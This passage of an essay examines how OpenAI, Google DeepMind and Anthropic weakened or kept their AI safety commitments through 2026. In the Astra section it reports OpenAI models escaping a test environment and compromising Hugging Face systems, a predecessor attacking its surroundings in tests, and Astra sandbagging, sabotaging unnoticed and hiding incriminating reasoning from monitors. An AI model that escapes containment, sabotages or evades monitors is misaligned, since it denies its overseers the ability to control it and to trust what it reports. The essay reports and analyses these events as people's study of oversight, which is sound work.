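In July 2023, four months before the board crisis, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its task was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which would become a smaller share of its total as it secured more. For example, if it had 100 units in July 2023 and 400 by the end of the four years, the promised 20 units would be only 5% of the total. The promise was still a substantial commitment, because every group in an AI company competes for computing power.

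The team reportedly never came close to receiving it. In May 2024 Fortune, citing half a dozen people familiar with the matter, reported that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. The same people said OpenAI had never explained whether the 20% meant a steady share each year or a total that could come mostly at the end. On the second interpretation, OpenAI still had three years to deliver, but the team no longer existed. Sutskever and Leike had resigned that month, and OpenAI had moved the remaining members into other research groups.

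Leike, who soon joined Anthropic, publicly explained why he left. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

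Someone who has just quit may overstate the case, and alignment research continued elsewhere in the company. But Altman did not dispute the complaint about computing power, and it matches what Fortune's sources described. This is the clearest example of drift in conduct among OpenAI's lapses, because the company made a specific promise of substantial resources to a team and dissolved that team within a year.

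### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its approach to safety, in December 2023. It also created a Safety Advisory Group of employees from across the company to assess risks. Under the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group can only make recommendations. The company's leaders accept or reject them, and the board's safety committee oversees the leaders.

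The framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development too. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

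The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. The reasoning is that if criminals can already use a competitor's unguarded model, strict rules on OpenAI's model will inconvenience its customers without preventing much crime. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the competitor has released such a system and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

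OpenAI could keep both this clause and its Charter promise to help a competitor that got ahead, although they seem to conflict, because the promise was about a careful competitor and the clause is about a careless one. However, if other developers adopt similar clauses, the least careful developer sets the minimum safeguards for all of them. The conditions limit the damage, and the public announcement is the most useful because outsiders can check it. OpenAI still judges the overall risk itself.

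OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that other company policies covered it. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated its Preparedness Framework. He had noticed that OpenAI no longer required tests on versions of a model with extra training for a particular purpose, unless it planned to release the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new version as clearly better than the old one, especially on the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes inside the company, but still "totally inadequate" against that risk.

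### The Astra pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by stopping some research. Then, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not previously monitored every training run and experiment in which models used tools.

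On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. A model crosses the Critical threshold if, for example, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and on 18 August it disclosed that its largest planned training run was also on hold.

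OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from the pause, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The timing made the pause a greater sacrifice, because Anthropic had argued only days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman, called the pause a positive sign.

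OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. Another breach would have been embarrassing shortly before an expected stock-market listing, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. In May, OpenAI (2026) had described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach in a document explaining how its practices fit laws such as California's. Ignoring the framework's Critical threshold three months later could therefore have been a legal problem as well as a broken promise.

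OpenAI soon ended the pause, restarting the large training run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their own leading models the same week.

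OpenAI first released GPT‑6 Astra to a limited group of organizations, and planned to give paying ChatGPT users and outside developers access within days. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) reports that developers paid the same price as for Anthropic's competing Fable models. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could have Astra review code for security flaws but not create attacks. OpenAI reserved advanced security work for a small group of testers, and planned to open it gradually to approved defenders. It also ran monitors that could interrupt a task if the model appeared to be doing something unauthorized.

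OpenAI had good evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, with the usual safeguards switched off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

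Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and Astra was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without detection when researchers told it to, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI had not seen the model do this of its own accord in those tests. The finding still mattered because monitoring was one of the protections on which OpenAI had based the release.

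Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on how literally one reads it. For a Critical model, the framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI halted only the work that fell short of its new rules. That is defensible if those rules amounted to a Critical standard. But in 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, and did not mention a new version in either of its early September announcements. In effect, OpenAI was still working out the standard that Astra had to meet.

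*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders for each risk all reported to the company's head of safety. In both accounts, separate people are responsible for separate risks, so much of the disagreement is about whether that still counts as a team.

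### Drift or adaptation

Critics can point to many changes that mostly favoured growth. OpenAI accepted investors, then removed the limits on their profits. It stopped saying that it didn't need to make a financial return. It gave its main long-term safety team less computing power than it had promised, and it gave itself permission to relax safeguards if a competitor behaved badly. No single change proves much, but a company that was only responding to new evidence should sometimes have found reasons to adopt stricter limits.

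Altman responds that nobody could have written the right rules in 2015 and that OpenAI has to update its positions as it learns. He accepts that OpenAI is now "a much larger force in the world" and promises to be open about when and why its principles change. His example is GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI hesitated to release in 2019. He now considers the worry about releasing them misplaced, but says it led OpenAI to release models in stages so that society can adjust to each one. He also says that OpenAI should be cautious when uncertain and loosen its rules as evidence comes in.

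This is a good defence of some changes. OpenAI had warned in the Charter that it would publish less, and a non-profit living on donations could not have paid for a model like Astra. But it is a poor defence of giving the Superalignment team less computing power, because AI systems became more capable after July 2023, which was a reason to give the team more.

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is the best evidence for Altman's account, because the company made real sacrifices to tighten its rules once the danger became concrete. At least some of the change outlasted Astra's release, since in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed isolated test environments, alignment tests and close monitoring of models inside the company among its safeguards. But the same events fit a less flattering explanation, that OpenAI acts on safety when a danger is immediate and embarrassing,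 and neglects research whose benefits are years away.

Outside checks would help distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI has become less ambitious about them. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it was important for companies like itself to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and possibly to independent review before training them. Under the 2025 framework, outsiders test a model's dangerous abilities only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. For Astra, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organizations but gave none of them a veto over the release.

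## Google DeepMind: safety conditions inside a parent company

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. The next year, Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". When the founders sold DeepMind to Google, they tried to protect its safety goals through the terms of the sale, whereas OpenAI's founders later put a non-profit board in charge of their company.

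DeepMind is a less clear case of safety branding than OpenAI because its stated mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. It still counts as one because its founders made safety a condition of selling the company, when Facebook had also shown interest in buying it.

### The terms of the sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million. Alex Turner, a research scientist on the lab's safety team until June 2026, writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis has said that under the agreement nothing from DeepMind would "be used for military or intelligence purposes".

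The founders also obtained an ethics board. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine investigation, Hodson described a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave this board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology if the company ever created it. One source said all three founders were members, but neither company had published the members' names. Later accounts describe a single meeting of a Google AI ethics board, held in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. It is unclear whether this was the same board. Musk attended the meeting and helped found OpenAI four months later.

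On paper the board was much stronger than Geron's ethics board, which could only give advice. But its power covered a technology that did not yet exist, not the products Google would build in the meantime. Presumably only the parties to the contract could enforce it, and the founders were now Google employees. Hodson estimated that Hassabis's stock from the sale was probably worth around £100 million.

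An early dispute over medical data showed that the founders had little power to keep their own projects. In 2016 Suleyman set up a health division, appointed an independent panel to review it, and promised never to link patient data with Google's accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google absorbed the separate division that was supposed to guarantee this promise, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract would move without a hospital's consent and that Google could not use the data for other products, so the promise itself may have survived.

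### The bid for independence

DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating for more autonomy. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Instead, an ethics board would review DeepMind's work, and most of its members would be executives at Google, the company the founders had wanted to restrain.

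After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google worried about losing its search business. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. The merger made him responsible for Gemini, Google's most important family of AI models, and tied his lab much more closely to Google's products and release dates.

### Google's weapons pledge

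Google's best-known promises about AI came from a staff protest, not from the DeepMind sale. In 2018 thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and that June published its AI Principles, which promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". DeepMind and its founders signed a separate public pledge that year not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

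Google gave up some business for its principles. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, although it also lacked some of the required certifications. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) quotes a New York Times report from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven.

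On 4 February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions. Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. When an interviewer later said that militaries, including those of the United States and Israel, were buying DeepMind's technology despite the terms of the 2014 sale, Hassabis did not deny it. He answered that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. Working with governments also helped Google work with regulated industries such as banking and health care.

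Hassabis added that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always weighed benefits against the risk of harm. Turner rightly objects that the point of a principle is to commit in advance, so that nobody can argue it away when a tempting contract arrives. A more dangerous world may justify dropping a ban on weapons work, but the ban was a different kind of promise from agreeing to judge each case.

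### The Pentagon agreement

Even without the ban, Google turned down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

Two months later Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to contract language Turner quotes from press reports, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions, and it must help adjust the model's safety settings on request.

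More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter against the deal. In May, staff in London began campaigning for union recognition. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service, according to Nolan (2026) in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

On 1 April, Turner had sent Hassabis a 25-page alternative proposal that would have required human control over each use of force and checks by a neutral auditor. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but they never gave him a verdict. Google's managers defended the eventual agreement as "a responsible approach to supporting national security", because it gave the military access to commercial models on standard terms.

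Google's defences against a model that deceives its users depend partly on trained people reading the model's written reasoning. Turner thinks Gemini probably runs on secure military computers with no connection to Google, and also worries that nobody with that training may be watching it there. This is informed guesswork because the details are secret, but Google could not easily check how well the safeguards worked on such a network.

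Most of Google's large competitors signed similar agreements, so its position in 2026 was ordinary for the industry. But Google had changed its position more than Amazon or Microsoft, which had long sold technology to the military and had no comparable ban to abandon.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google published a new version of its safety framework on the same day it dropped the weapons pledge (Semafor, *Google releases new AI safety framework*, 2025). The company loosened its rules on who could use its models while adding detail to those on what the models might do.

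| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2024 | First thresholds for dangerous abilities |
| 2.0 | February 2025 | Recommended security for each threshold; measures against deceptive models |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Threshold for harmful manipulation; more on models that resist human control |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Earlier thresholds for less severe harm; stronger protection against theft by insiders |

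Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out its main thresholds as Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches one could cause severe harm if Google took no precautions, for example by helping people with few resources build a biological weapon. Staff test a new model before its first general release and set "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels to give themselves time to prepare. If the model reaches a critical level, they add safeguards such as monitoring users and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. They then estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that this risk is acceptable.

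Google can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the argument, and no outsider has a veto. The framework does not identify this function, whereas version 2.0 named internal councils that might review the company's plans. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI, says readers still cannot tell who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. One candidate for the governance function is the Responsibility and Safety Council, which Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes as an internal group that reviews projects and is chaired by two Google DeepMind executives.

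Google has made no clear promise to stop training a dangerous model. If the danger is misuse, Google requires safeguards before releasing the model outside the company, but not before using it internally or developing it further. Further development depends on protecting the model from theft, and Google can meet that condition by matching the security other companies give to similar models.

A model reaches one of Google's thresholds for AI research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result. Google could therefore confirm that a model had reached this threshold only after the acceleration had begun, although its alert thresholds are supposed to provide some warning.

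Google's release commitments also depend on its competitors. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may count that as a reason why its own release would add little risk. Unlike OpenAI, Google has not promised to announce when it relies on this exception or to stay more protective than the competitor. Google recommends very strong security for a model that could replace any of its AI research teams, but insists that the whole field must adopt it. This is reasonable, since a thief can steal from the least secure company, but it weakens Google's commitment for the most dangerous models.

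Google's record on releases is mixed. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published safety details only weeks later. In August, British lawmakers complained about the delay, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google said it had kept its public commitments.

Google was more cautious in September 2026, when it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being over safety concerns (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes sections on independent outside testing and on whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests. The delay hurt Google because it was trying to catch up after its previous large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed several release dates. But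 Google's caution did not set it apart, because OpenAI had also begun with a limited release of Astra earlier in September.

### A seat at the table

Hassabis has defended his choice to work within Google. In passages from his biography that Turner quotes, he says he first wanted safety arrangements that did not rely on anyone's goodwill. He came to think that a board would probably fail under real pressure, and that people who wrote strict rules years in advance would set the wrong limits. So he decided to earn Google's trust and be "at the table" when safety problems arose.

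Hassabis did gain resources from the sale. Google covered DeepMind's losses, which reached £282 million in 2017 alone, without demanding a product that could pay for them. DeepMind went on to build AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and Hassabis and a colleague won a Nobel prize for it. The sale also gave DeepMind's founders influence over a company that would probably have built powerful AI without them. The latest framework refers to "Google" instead of "Google DeepMind", a small sign that rules that began in the lab now apply to its parent company.

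OpenAI's experience in 2023 partly supports Hassabis's doubts about boards, since its directors used their power and then lost the fight. Turner replies that an executive who takes part in decisions faces the same pressure as a board, with company shares and friendships at stake and less transparency. He also points out that Hassabis embraced this approach only after Google refused him a more independent structure. The Pentagon contract is good evidence for Turner's view, because it contains no binding limit on the uses that worried staff most. Hassabis may have prevented something worse in private, but outsiders can't know.

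Influence that depends on one person can also end when that person changes jobs. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control and became Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the lab. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs it and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

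Hassabis has also looked for safeguards outside the company. In July he proposed a US standards body for frontier AI, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. Such a body could also bind Google's competitors, which would remove Google's main excuse for weakening its safeguards to match theirs.

DeepMind is the best example among AI labs of what safety-minded founders can achieve without controlling their company. The founders kept a strong research programme and helped build a detailed system of safety tests, neither of which conflicted much with Google's interests. They lost when Google wanted the health division, a unified AI lab or military customers. Lack of control cannot fully explain these losses, because OpenAI had no parent company and also signed a Pentagon agreement.

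The 2014 agreement's condition on AGI may still be untested. Hassabis told staff in August that AGI felt "close at hand", but Google has never published the agreement, so the public does not know whether an ethics board would still have any say over AGI.

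## Anthropic's promises and how they changed

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. OpenAI already had a safety mission and a non-profit board, but they left to start a new company. DeepMind's founders had instead tried to protect their safety goals inside a larger company.

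Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has said in interviews that the group believed AI models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, but that size alone would not make the models safe. He has also said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision for a company, and better to leave with people you trust and try your own.

Anthropic registered as a public benefit corporation and described itself from the start as an AI safety and research company. It told recruits, investors and governments that safety was its reason for existing, which makes it the clearest case of safety branding among the AI labs.

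### From near the frontier to the front

Anthropic's early documents show some reluctance to speed up the competition. In a March 2023 statement of its views, the company argued that it had to work with very capable models because the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. But it wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to accelerate progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and released it only after the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

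Anthropic presented a more ambitious plan to investors in a pitch document that leaked in April 2023. The company proposed building a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day, and predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that the model beat competitors, including OpenAI's GPT-4, on most standard tests. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, then said Dario Amodei had told him that Anthropic would not release a model that meaningfully advanced the frontier. Anthropic had never published such a promise. Outsiders cannot check Amodei's exact words in a private conversation, and he may have been describing a plan rather than making a commitment. Still, a company that raises money and recruits staff on its reputation for safety benefits from private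 assurances as well as published ones.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives an insider's account of the same change. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left around August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, and then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. He says it eventually came to see it as desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems.

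Zarkesh arrived after Claude 3, so he could have witnessed only the last of these changes. The 2023 statement supports what he says about staying near the frontier. His account of the earliest doubts is harder to confirm, although it fits with Anthropic keeping the first Claude for research.

The best evidence for Anthropic's latest strategy is the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A prospectus has to warn investors about threats to the business, so some of this is legal caution. But in 2023 Anthropic was worried about speeding up AI progress, and by 2026 it was telling investors that it must not fall behind in speeding it up. This is the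 largest drift in Anthropic's history, and none of the company's published commitments ruled it out.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made its most specific promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework it published in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model had a certain dangerous ability, Anthropic would need a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). A model that could help people with modest resources make a biological weapon, for instance, would need ASL-3 safeguards, which include automatic filters for dangerous requests and better protection against theft. Anthropic specified ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it understood more.

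These levels mattered because of the pause commitment. In a passage Williams and Freund quote, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic says that having to meet its ASL-3 requirements pushed it to build increasingly accurate filters. It began using the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

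But Anthropic had begun loosening the policy well before then. The first version let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly malicious developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, added the broader exception for competitors without equivalent safeguards, which also required Anthropic to press the US government to act. So the promise was close to unconditional for only about thirteen months. In the policy's list of changes for that version, Anthropic didn't mention the wider exception, and said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards.

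Anthropic (2026), a public log of updates to the policy, records some small failures from the first year. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version of the policy allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three, because Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

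In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In its log, Anthropic called that month's changes minor and mentioned a new commitment to reconsider the thresholds regularly, but not the promise that commitment replaced. In May, the month it began using ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that people seeking biological weapons were more likely to bypass a public model's safeguards than to steal a model, and that few employees were capable of such a theft.

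### What version 3.0 changed

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | General promise to pause without adequate safeguards, with an exception for competitors' conduct | General promise removed; promises to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
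| Protecting models from theft by foreign states | Required at a future level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Triggered a written case that the risks were acceptable | Threshold removed; a higher one remains |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Sabotage by a widely trusted model | No separate category | Added |
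| Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymous reporting, yearly outside check of procedures | Required | Kept |
| Safety goals | No public roadmap | Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Overall level of risk | No regular report | Risk Report every three to six months |

The Roadmap is a public list of goals, such as inventing much stronger ways to protect models from theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the goals are "not hard commitments", although Anthropic promises to publicly grade its progress.

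A Risk Report has to explain what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It covers the models Anthropic sells and some that it uses only internally. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the analysis is good enough. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body described below, must also approve it.

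Anthropic also promised outside review of these reports, but made it compulsory only when two conditions are both met. The model must be "highly capable", meaning roughly that it could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and Anthropic must have redacted the public report so heavily that outside researchers could not judge it. Reviewers cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they can publish their criticisms. No model met both conditions when Anthropic released version 3.0, though Anthropic was already running trials of the process.

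In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it can show that the risks are contained. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise would apply if Anthropic and two competitors were a few months apart and one of those competitors had weak safeguards, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and not every competitor would be careful. Anthropic gives a similar situation as its reason for rewriting the policy.

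### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused while others continued, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It adds that its models had come to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results were not good evidence that the risk was high either. It also says governments had done less than it had hoped. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

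Anthropic illustrates how hard the higher levels would be with SL5, a security standard that the research organization RAND describes as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. But the standard Anthropic turned into an industry recommendation was SL4, which is less demanding and may only be expensive. The difficulty of SL5 is therefore no reason to drop SL4.

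Williams and Freund, who analysed the change for GovAI, disliked it at first but later viewed it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option, because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to play down the danger of its models. They also thought the Risk Reports went further than anything other labs published.

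They still saw real losses. Releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have drawn attention from the public and perhaps regulators, and a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. Admitting in a Risk Report that the danger is too high will not get the same reaction. They also thought Anthropic could have promised minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, and objected that it largely evaluates its own work.

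Many people had understood the pause commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. Defenders can point to the exception for competitors' conduct, but version 3.0, which withdrew the promise, describes the old policy as committing Anthropic to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It was therefore reasonable for critics to read the promise as unconditional, since Anthropic described it that way too.

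Strictly speaking, Anthropic changed the promise before having to keep it, since nobody has shown that the old policy required a pause that Anthropic refused to make. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do the whole job of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold two weeks later, which was uncomfortable timing, though Anthropic still addressed the subject in a published report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

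The changes in 2025 also came shortly before or just as the requirements took effect. Companies probably learn most about a rule when they first have to follow it, and some of Anthropic's corrections look sensible. But, as with Google's weapons pledge, a promise is worth little if the company weakens it once it has to be kept. Williams and Freund were less troubled than others partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If well-informed observers doubted the promise all along, it gave outsiders much less information about Anthropic than it seemed to in 2023.

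### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic changed the policy again in April (twice), May and July 2026, and some of the changes made it stricter. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of any Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. This partly addresses the complaint about self-grading, because a review no longer depends on the two narrow conditions. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose every removal from a published report. It also narrowed the group entitled to see the complete text from all employees with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees.

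Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks it should. Any company may do that, so the clarification reassures readers but doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

Other revisions moved the thresholds. Version 3.0 covered AI that could significantly help well-supported teams build biological or chemical weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Version 3.3 made this threshold harder to reach by requiring that the AI be able to stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. It also made the threshold easier to reach by including weapons that are only comparable to COVID-19.

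The threshold for automated AI research matters more, because it determines when a model counts as highly capable, and so when the promises to delay can apply. The threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI plausibly causes AI progress to double in speed. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

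Under version 3.4, the threshold is crossed only if progress accelerates. If human research slowed and AI made up the difference, keeping progress at its old pace, the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic reasons that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, not steady progress. The definition is coherent, but it allows AI to take over a great deal of AI research before the strictest promises apply.

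The wording has clearly drifted across the versions. Anthropic used to promise to stop unless it could make a dangerous model safe, and now mostly promises to explain why it is going ahead. The explanations are more detailed than before, and the Trust has gained some power to have them checked.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to address the problem that OpenAI tried to solve with a non-profit board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, describes a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gradually gain the power to elect most of Anthropic's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

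Critics soon asked who could overrule the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, from AI Lab Watch, noted that shareholders could apparently change or abolish the Trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that similarly said a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such power in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

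loops also found a more immediate weakness. As of early October 2026, the Trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors but had left one of those seats empty since a resignation in May. That made it three directors against three, and the chief executive had the power to break ties. The Trust's directors therefore could not outvote the others, even though its majority was the main point of the design.

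Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out a new arrangement for the public company. The Trust holds a special share that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Other employees get a third type of share that lets them vote only on certain matters.

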